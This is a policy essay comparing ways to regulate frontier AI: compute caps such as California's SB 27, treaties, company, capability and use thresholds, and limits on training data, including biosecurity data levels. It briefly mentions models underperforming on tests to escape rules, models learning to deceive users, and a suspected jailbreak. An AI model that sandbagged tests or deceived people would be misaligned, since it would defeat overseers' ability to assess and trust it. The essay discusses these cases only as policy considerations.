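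A weakness of limiting the share of chips a company may use for research is that the number can still grow. Under a 30% limit, a company with 100,000 chips may use 30,000 for research. If it doubles its fleet to serve more customers, it may use 60,000. The limit slows the company relative to what it could otherwise do, but its research compute would hold steady only if the percentage fell as the company grew.

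### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose a cap on research compute and a waiting period. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill targets the five fastest-moving AI companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

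*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit that would apply from 1 April 2027. A "very large frontier developer" could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. A company falls into this class if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months.

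The waiting period would restart each time a developer changed a frontier model's parameters. During the waiting period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the developer's training methods. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

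From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their compute use and their models' capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a companion bill, AB 1, would lower the compute threshold in California's existing law, SB 53, to 10^25 FLOP and place outside evaluators in the companies. Lawmakers also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

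The most detailed criticism of SB 27 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who want it to pass and advised the Secure AI Project on it. They think the bill could gain a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. In August they recommended choosing either minimum shares or a waiting period. They now think a research cap and a waiting period work well together, because the cap would slow research immediately and the waiting period would matter more once AI systems do most of the research.

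Their main objection is to the exemption for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. Neither the research cap nor the waiting period covers work on such models, so a company could move its research to them. Suppose the wait were nine months and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. A new model at the 10^25 limit would then match a nine-month-old model trained with 2.3 times as much compute, and the exemption would weaken the rules only modestly. But some estimates of the yearly gain are as high as sixtyfold. At that rate, the new model would match a nine-month-old one trained with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the wait would hardly restrain anyone. Lifland and colleagues believe progress is already fast enough to make the exemption a serious loophole, and they recommend removing or revising it.

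They also worry about who would count as a very large developer. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company that shifted to smaller models might escape the research cap. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model without waiting and without affecting that developer's cap, and their findings might reach the developer.

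The bill would require independent checks of the compute figures only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit companies in the meantime. Each developer could choose how to measure its own operations, so it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. For each violation and each day, fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill has yet to specify.

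Timing may matter more than any of this. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and one of them puts the median date in May. California's legislature begins its main work on 4 January, less than three months before the limits would apply (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). Congress could also override the state. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

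### Rivals abroad

Scher and colleagues largely accept the objection that if one country stops, others may carry on. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore propose a treaty. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and might face sanctions or, as a last resort, direct action to disrupt their projects.

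The treaty's weak point is its lack of political support. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect that to change if leaders understand the risk, and suggest starting with less demanding steps such as sharing information.

Lifland and colleagues make a case for the United States acting alone in the meantime. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would also slow China, though by how much is uncertain. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A domestic cap would probably reduce the American lead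 by less than a simple comparison of speeds suggests, but it would still reduce it.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A ceiling would also delay any good that stronger models might do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would limit the loss by letting people keep using existing models and letting the treaty organisation approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Aguirre argues that specialised or closely supervised tools could deliver most of what people want from AI. SB 27 would be even less restrictive, since companies could use as much compute as they liked to serve customers.

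Capable models might improve safety by helping researchers learn how to control stronger ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this, because early systems may not be good enough at the work, and systems that are good enough may already be dangerous or untrustworthy. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful. They would let companies advance when there is strong evidence of safety, partly to give researchers more time with capable models. A fixed ceiling would stop companies from advancing even when they had such evidence.

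Critics also fear the power a ceiling would give governments. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto decisions by the treaty's technical body, and officials would track researchers as well as chips. Oversight would begin at 10^22 FLOP, or about $10,000 of compute at the rate used above. A university group could use that much compute, and would then have to show inspectors its code and training data unless the treaty organisation made an exception.

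Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such powers. They compare this danger with that of the present course, which they think could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, with few checks on how they used it. The comparison holds only if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is far away, the treaty would impose surveillance long before the concentration of power it is meant to prevent could occur.

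Aguirre's version would intrude less because officials would receive readings from the hardware without seeing data or models, and only a few large companies would face requirements. He acknowledges that government control over computing power would look a lot like nationalising it, but prefers that to governments taking over the most powerful AI systems.

Some critics of SB 27 instead expect the rules to protect the biggest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That seems right for the research cap and the waiting period, which would not apply to smaller rivals.

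### What happens when a ceiling lifts

While a ceiling is in force, researchers can still invent better training methods. When it is lifted, companies could apply several years of these inventions to their largest clusters all at once. Capability might then jump suddenly instead of increasing gradually, as it would have without the ceiling.

The jump could be very large. If efficiency improves threefold each year, it will be 243 times higher after five years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would then be equivalent to one of about 10^29 FLOP with the original methods. Chips would accumulate too, because the draft treaty lets factories keep making them as long as inspectors can track them. Efficiency gains would also weaken the ceiling while it is in force. The highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. With threefold gains each year, a run at the lowest ceiling could match one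 at the highest with the original methods in a little over six years. With sixtyfold gains, that would take less than two years.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, a step they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They point out that progress can come in bursts. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They think a ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs contained no new methods.

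The ceiling could also end gradually. The treaty organisation could raise the limit in steps, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait until a closely monitored international project was ready to take over frontier development. A rule that one country adopts alone gives less assurance of a gradual end, because that country may repeal it after an election.

The research ban is the hardest part of the plan to enforce. A new training method can start as an idea in someone's head, and much of the early work needs little compute. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

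Research compute caps are a milder answer. Developers need experiments to find out which ideas work, so a company with less compute for experiments should build up fewer unused improvements. SB 27 would achieve this only in part, because it exempts models below 10^25 FLOP. Companies could keep testing new methods on those models and save the best methods until they could use them on larger models without limits.

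## The case for judging companies, capabilities or uses instead of compute

A filter or a ceiling based on training compute makes sense only if models that took little compute are also fairly safe. Governor Newsom doubted this when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*.

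That same month OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Anthropic endorsed California's later law, SB 53, but warned that the law's 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models.

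Critics of compute thresholds disagree about what should replace them. Some would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI, and some would test what each model can do. Others would base rules on how people use AI, how many people rely on it or what harm it causes.

### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked three research leaders to advise the state. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It describes four things a threshold can measure: the developer (its number of employees, for example), the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's performance on tests, and the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it).

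They advise legislators to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups should measure company size, while a law against misuse of a particular skill should test for that skill. Legislators should also ask how early and how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few showed any sign of complying.

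Bommasani and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that compute does well on these practical questions, but they also list five defects:

- Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute.
- Training methods improve so fast that a threshold may need very frequent updates.
- Compute predicts risk poorly because it does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.
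- Developers are shifting compute from training models to running them.
- Distillation and synthetic data make it harder to decide which operations to count.

They conclude that legislators should not use training compute alone and that, if used at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position. Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on being able to replace the measure, not just update the threshold.

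### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI developers, whatever models they build. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what these companies would have to do, which could range from publishing safety information to undergoing the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

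Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal procedures fail, whereas they can approve a medicine as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their models, and because one compromised model could affect others if the company uses it to train them or to monitor the company's security.

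A rule for companies can cover dangers that no single model's compute total would reveal. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might also have a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

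It also helps with capabilities that appear after release. A developer can give an existing model new tools or more time to reason without increasing its training compute. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for screening models at the training stage but cannot govern what happens afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report major new capabilities at regular intervals, so lawmakers would not have to define when an altered model counts as a new one. Anthropic (2026) similarly proposes a federal law that would require new safety documentation whenever a developer adds a major capability, and a risk report at least every six months.

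Whether a law covers a company can depend on which financial measure the law uses. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion of its investors' money in a year and sells nothing. SB 53's heavier duties would not apply, because they are limited to developers with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's requirements for "large" developers would not apply either, because they are limited to developers with revenue above $50 million as well as $1 billion in AI spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover the laboratory. Anthropic's proposal would also cover it if it trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, since Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal's financial test can be met by either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A threshold based only on compute would cover the laboratory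 if it trained a large model, but not if it spent the money on experiments with small ones.

A company might try to evade a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious.

A more serious problem is that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, which is why Bommasani and colleagues consider generic thresholds based on the developer undesirable. They give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and add that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. Such thresholds could also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only AI spending, which avoids catching those companies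 but can still miss small developers. A 10^26 FLOP training run costs roughly $100 million, so a company could train a model that SB 53 covers and still spend far less than $1 billion a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest companies would still need separate oversight because their models would pose new or greater risks.

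### Testing what a model can do

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best system's. If the best system scored 60 a year ago, any such system that scores at least 60 today is at the frontier, even if its developer used little compute.

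This threshold rises automatically as AI improves, but the number of systems it covers depends on the pace of progress. When progress is fast, last year's best score is far below today's and many systems can reach it, but only a few near the top qualify when progress is slow. The definition could also miss a specialised model that does poorly on general tests but is dangerous in one field, so the paper suggests separate thresholds for specific risks.

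Supporters of capability thresholds say that a fixed compute figure will soon cover too many models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, is more comfortable with compute as a proxy but also wants definitions to focus on capability and to be updated over time.

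Leading companies already use capability thresholds internally. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes safety frameworks under which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthen security and restrict deployment when a model reaches certain abilities.

The US government adopted a capability threshold in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

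Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to cheat on, but developers may not know whether the government will review their models. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

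Capability tests can catch a small model that a compute threshold would ignore. But if a model underperforms on a test, a rule based on the score will not apply to it. A compute threshold could still cover that model, because its score doesn't change how much compute was used to train it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold could discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new legal duties. A compute threshold avoids this because the duty to test applies before anyone knows the result. Test results also come too late for some precautions, since a developer that learns after training that a rule covers its model can no longer change how it handled the training data.

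A rule that relies on a single test before release can also miss flaws that people discover once they start using a model. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government issued a directive against it, partly because of a dispute over a suspected jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*).

### Regulating use, reach and harm

People who prefer to regulate uses argue that developers should be free to experiment and that the law should govern how people use the results. Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" in areas such as employment, housing, lending or healthcare. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also mention a Utah law on high-risk interactions and a Texas law that bans certain uses. Rules like these can cover a program that unfairly rejects job applicants,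 even if it is too small to meet any compute threshold.

Maldonado thinks laws on use should exist separately, alongside frontier laws. Frontier laws deal with mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, while laws on use deal with harms such as discrimination and surveillance. On this view, regulating uses complements compute thresholds but cannot replace them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a stronger objection. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will usually be unable to detect or fix the problem, and they may be its victims. Rules on use also place duties on far more people. Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025, would have required companies that used AI in important decisions to produce risk plans and impact assessments, with an exception for small businesses. Its definition of a decision was so broad that advertising a job on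 social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Companies facing such rules might not use AI at all, even where it would be safe and useful.

A government can also regulate models according to their reach, as the EU's AI Act does in part by counting business users. This can identify a modest model that thousands of companies depend on, but not a dangerous model before release, when it has no users. Counting users is also difficult for open-weight models, because people can run them without telling the developer.

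Another approach is to respond to harm. Bommasani and colleagues propose a system for reporting adverse events, like those governments use for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. Regulators could learn about kinds of harm nobody had thought to test for. But some evidence from vaccine reporting suggests that many people do not report incidents even when the law requires it. Regulators would also usually learn of a danger only after something had gone wrong.

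Governments can also punish the people who cause harm. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting those who use AI to break into computers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the department would need fresh findings to renew it. But this power would apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so the department could not use it to suspend a smaller model that posed the same danger.

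### One small model under each rule

A hypothetical firm with 40 employees trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP for about $5 million. The model is more than a year behind the best models on general tests, but it finds and exploits software flaws about as well as they do. The firm sells access to a few hundred businesses.

| Rule | Would it cover the model? | When could it take effect? |
|---|---|---|
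| EU AI Act | Basic duties apply; stricter ones apply only if the Commission designates the model | Designation requires officials to learn of its abilities |
| California SB 53 | No, it used a twentieth of the threshold | Never |
| A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it used five times the limit | Before training |
| A $1 billion threshold for company research spending | No | Never |
| A definition based on general capability | No, it is more than a year behind | Never, unless it improves |
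| A separate threshold for cyber capability | Yes, if the test reveals its skills | After training, ideally before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if it passes the NSA's threshold, but the firm has to volunteer | Before release |
| A law on consequential decisions | Only if someone uses it for hiring, lending or similar decisions | When someone uses it that way |
| Prosecution or incident reports | Yes, if someone uses it to cause harm | After the harm |

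The ban would stop the model, but it would also stop a harmless translation model that used the same compute. The cyber test is more precise, but if the model scored below its real ability, the firm could release it without further checks, and officials might learn what it could do only from an attack. The same could happen if the score were accurate but a customer later gave the model better tools. If the model's developer had spent $2 billion a year on AI research, the spending threshold would have covered the model from the start.

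Even an accurate test of cyber capabilities helps only if firms run it on their models. The government could require the test for every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but that would cover hundreds of models. Giving them all a short automated test and fully evaluating only the few with high scores would cost less than evaluating every model in depth.

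## The case for limits on training data

A firm may be able to train a dangerous model while staying below every compute and spending threshold, but it still needs suitable data. A government could set a threshold for the amount of data, restrict particular kinds of content, or require developers to disclose what data they used.

### What a token threshold would count

The EU's AI Act lets officials consider the size of a model's training dataset when they decide whether the model poses systemic risk, but it sets no numerical threshold. A regulator who wanted to set a threshold would first have to decide what to count.

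Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same text can produce different token counts. Repetition also affects the count, because a model that goes through a dataset of 1 trillion tokens ten times processes 10 trillion tokens. The size of the dataset measures how much material the model has seen, and the number of tokens processed measures how much training it has had.

Synthetic data causes another problem. If it didn't count toward the limit, developers could replace web pages with versions rewritten by another model. Counting it would treat a token of ordinary web text the same as a token from a much stronger model, even though researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 distilled examples.

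Images, audio and video have no natural size in tokens, because each model design converts them differently. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the form on which developers describe their training data, avoids the conversion by giving each type of data its own ranges. For text, the ranges are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The ranges for images are divided at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and for video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. Developers measure the data after cleaning it and before training, which suggests that repeated passes over the same data do not count. The totals include synthetic text because they cover all sources.

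These ranges are too wide to work as thresholds. The 9 trillion tokens used for Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B fall in the same range as a dataset of 1 billion tokens, which is 9,000 times smaller.

Even a precise token count would mostly repeat what compute already shows. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so tokens and compute tend to rise together. The exceptions are small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on relatively little. The table shows the formula applied to two real models and one hypothetical one.

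| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Above 10 trillion tokens? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover Qwen3-8B and miss a model that took more than ten times as much compute to train. That could be useful to a regulator who worries about small models because they are cheap to run and easy to copy. As a general measure of capability, though, a token count leaves out both the size of the model and the quality of the text. A developer who kept only the best tenth of its text might get a better model with a much lower count. A token threshold therefore makes more sense alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

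### Why supporters of content limits focus on biology

A token count does not show whether any of the data is dangerous. Advocates of content limits focus on biology because they think a small part of biological data accounts for much of the risk.

In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University guesses that about 99% of biological data could stay open to everyone. She is most concerned about functional data, which links a pathogen's genetic sequence to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an earlier paper that Pannu co-wrote, describes the shortage of such data as a current barrier to more capable models. *From capability uplift to capability governance* cites a 2025 report by the US National Academies that treats data availability as a leading indicator of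 AI capability.

Functional data is also easier to control than most of what goes into a model. Producing it takes a laboratory, money and expertise, whereas computing power and programming help are widely available. Academic biologists routinely share and modify each other's models, and Pannu doubts that anyone could persuade them to restrict access to them. If governments controlled the most hazardous data instead, researchers could keep sharing most models freely.

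Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but a biological model, which works with DNA or protein sequences, cannot detect what its user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore argues that safety depends mostly on controls outside the model, including limits on data, and warns that no single layer of protection is enough.

The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which models DNA, voluntarily excluded data on certain viruses, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But as long as the excluded data is public, somebody else can fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall hazardous data once it is on the open web. Supporters of limits therefore want to control the data before developers can get it.

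Pannu expects such controls to work mainly against lone individuals and small groups. Anyone can now download most of this data anonymously, so she thinks even minor barriers would help. In her view, states have little use for a pandemic virus because they could not easily protect their own people from it. She hopes this gives China and the United States a reason to cooperate.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

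At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. Two papers from overlapping groups then proposed such controls: *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), in *Science*, and the more technical *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

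| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Everyone | None required; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) | Users with managed access | Access logs, detection of unusual activity, download limits, risk scores, a record of each user's purpose |
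| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape diagnostic tests | Users with accredited identities | As above, plus physical security keys, watermarks and monitoring across institutions |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | As above, plus secure research environments, decoy records and checks on how users type and move the cursor |
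| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance | As above, plus facial recognition and detailed records of where data came from |

Data about one virus can fall into several levels. The genome alone of a human virus belongs in BDL-1. Data from experiments that measure how its proteins help it evade immunity belong in BDL-3. If the virus comes from a family with pandemic potential, results that identify variants better at evading immunity than natural strains belong in BDL-4. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels (BSLs), but the levels do not correspond, so work in a BSL-3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

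Some of the safeguards come from ordinary computer security. One is a decoy, a fake record with a subtle flaw, such as a protein that could not fold, placed where few legitimate users would look. If someone opens it, the data's owner learns of a possible intruder. Different stretches of DNA can code for the same protein, so a pattern of harmless substitutions could serve as a watermark that identifies a leaked copy. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several of these methods are immature. Watermarks, for example, may not survive later editing or laboratory work.

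The most important safeguard at the top two levels is a trusted research environment, which keeps the data in one place and brings the researcher's code to it. Scientists prove their identity and sign an agreement about the project before running their code on isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections. Reviewers check the results before anything leaves, and the operator can refuse to release the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Without that restriction, a scientist could publish the model and give everyone the abilities that the controls are meant to contain.

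OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse patient records in England in this way. But such systems have not yet had to handle large AI training runs, which would need expensive computing clusters inside the secure environment. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and local or regional committees would review the classifications by a guaranteed deadline. The Board or some of its members would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many earlier US rules on risky biology, these would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

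The current definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 are not precise enough for that purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, because the phrase leaves too much to local judgment. Yet they define these levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn. They recognise that the definitions need more work and want the Board to replace them with lists of viral families, data types and quantities.

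### An earlier threshold for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had taken a simpler approach based on both the type of data and the amount of compute. It set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, or about $100,000 of compute, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order and the BDL framework would cover different things. A model trained mostly on crop genomes could cross the order's threshold even if its training data included nothing about human viruses. A general chatbot could be trained on a large collection of virus data without crossing it, because biological sequences would still be a small part of its training data. Pannu points out that many tools for designing biological molecules are small enough for a single research group to train, so some could fall below even 10^23. The BDL framework would restrict access to hazardous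 data whatever the size of the model.

On the other hand, a compute threshold is far easier to apply. An official needs only the model's total training compute and a rough idea of what the training data contains, while the BDL framework requires experts to judge individual datasets. Mistakes also mattered less under the order because it imposed only reporting duties. An error under the BDL framework could keep a scientist from using the data at all.

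### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an author at the University of Virginia, praises the BDL framework but asks how it would have worked in early 2020. Researchers around the world were studying how the new virus's spike protein attached to human cells and how mutations might help it escape antibodies, and much of their data might have belonged in BDL-3 or BDL-4.

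Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. They would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

The blog post argues in response that an exception is hardest to use when it is most needed. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had met.

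Restricting the genome itself would probably have caused little delay. Under the proposed levels it would have been BDL-1 data, available to anyone with managed access, which is still slower than downloading it from a public web page. Pannu does not address this objection directly in the interview, but says that designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast and that clinical trials, regulatory approval and distribution took much longer. A short wait for data would have been a small part of the total time, but it could still have delayed every later step.

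The objection is stronger because, by her account, researchers knew to target the spike protein from earlier work on the virus behind the SARS outbreak years before. If similar work had been in a restricted level in January 2020, an exception limited to the virus causing the current outbreak would not have released it. Approved researchers could have used it inside a secure environment, but a team new to the field would have had to apply.

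The framework covers only newly created data, so it would not have restricted research published before it began. But in a future pandemic, the useful background research might well be restricted. Governments could reduce the delay by approving vaccine teams in advance and by deciding ahead of time which events lift the restrictions, and for which related viruses. The blog post calls for a fast exception that doesn't wait for committees. However, an automatic exception would open data about a dangerous new virus when the case for protecting that data was also strong.

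### Other objections to restricting biological data

Controls also affect science between pandemics. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports warnings that controls could slow research and international collaboration. The World Health Organization considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics, monitoring established diseases and tracking drug resistance. Pannu estimates that 99% of data would stay open, but this only partly answers the concern, because she has no measurements to support the figure and it does not show how many scientists need the remaining data. BDL-1 alone covers genetic sequences from every virus that infects animals or plants.

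Experience with similar controls partly supports the critics. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this record themselves and propose deadlines and appeals as remedies. They also suggest that standardised, centralised data could help legitimate researchers train better models. Pannu estimates that the rules at the top two levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer.

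Some experts doubt that restricting pathogen data would do much to prevent dangerous abilities, because methods for designing biological molecules often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If models can predict dangerous properties without functional data, the framework places its strictest controls on the wrong data and would need revision.

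The framework has another gap because it covers only new data. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the genetic sequence of smallpox and instructions for making the related horsepox virus are already online. The framework could still accomplish a good deal if the most useful data does not yet exist. Pannu describes today's biological datasets as messy and expects robotic laboratories to produce far more systematic ones. The rules would need to be adopted before laboratories publish those datasets.

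Controls in one country would also be incomplete, because data crosses borders easily. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, discuss why American leadership would matter, given that US laboratories produce most of the high-level data. They mention conditions on NIH grants and a mandatory federal system as ways to enforce the rules. Grant conditions would be quicker to introduce but would miss companies that take no NIH money. Officials might also have trouble finding violations. Pannu knows of no system that automatically searches the internet for hazardous datasets.

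The framework addresses only part of the danger from large language models. Pannu distinguishes biological design tools, which give experts new abilities, from chatbots, which can help people who know less. The BDL definitions cover data about viruses and their properties, not the general laboratory techniques that a chatbot may learn from textbooks and published papers. Pannu expects AI agents to operate biological models and laboratory robots together, which may blur the distinction between chatbots and design tools. Until then, limits on functional data would do more to restrain specialised models than to prevent a chatbot from helping a beginner.

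### China's limits on unlawful content

China already restricts the content of training data for general chatbots. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public and sets numerical limits on "illegal and unhealthy" information. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard in its *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

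Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that source. After collecting data, it must sample it again, and may not train on data from any source that fails the same test. A source can be a website's domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. Because the 5% limit applies to each source separately, a company cannot dilute a bad source with clean text from elsewhere.

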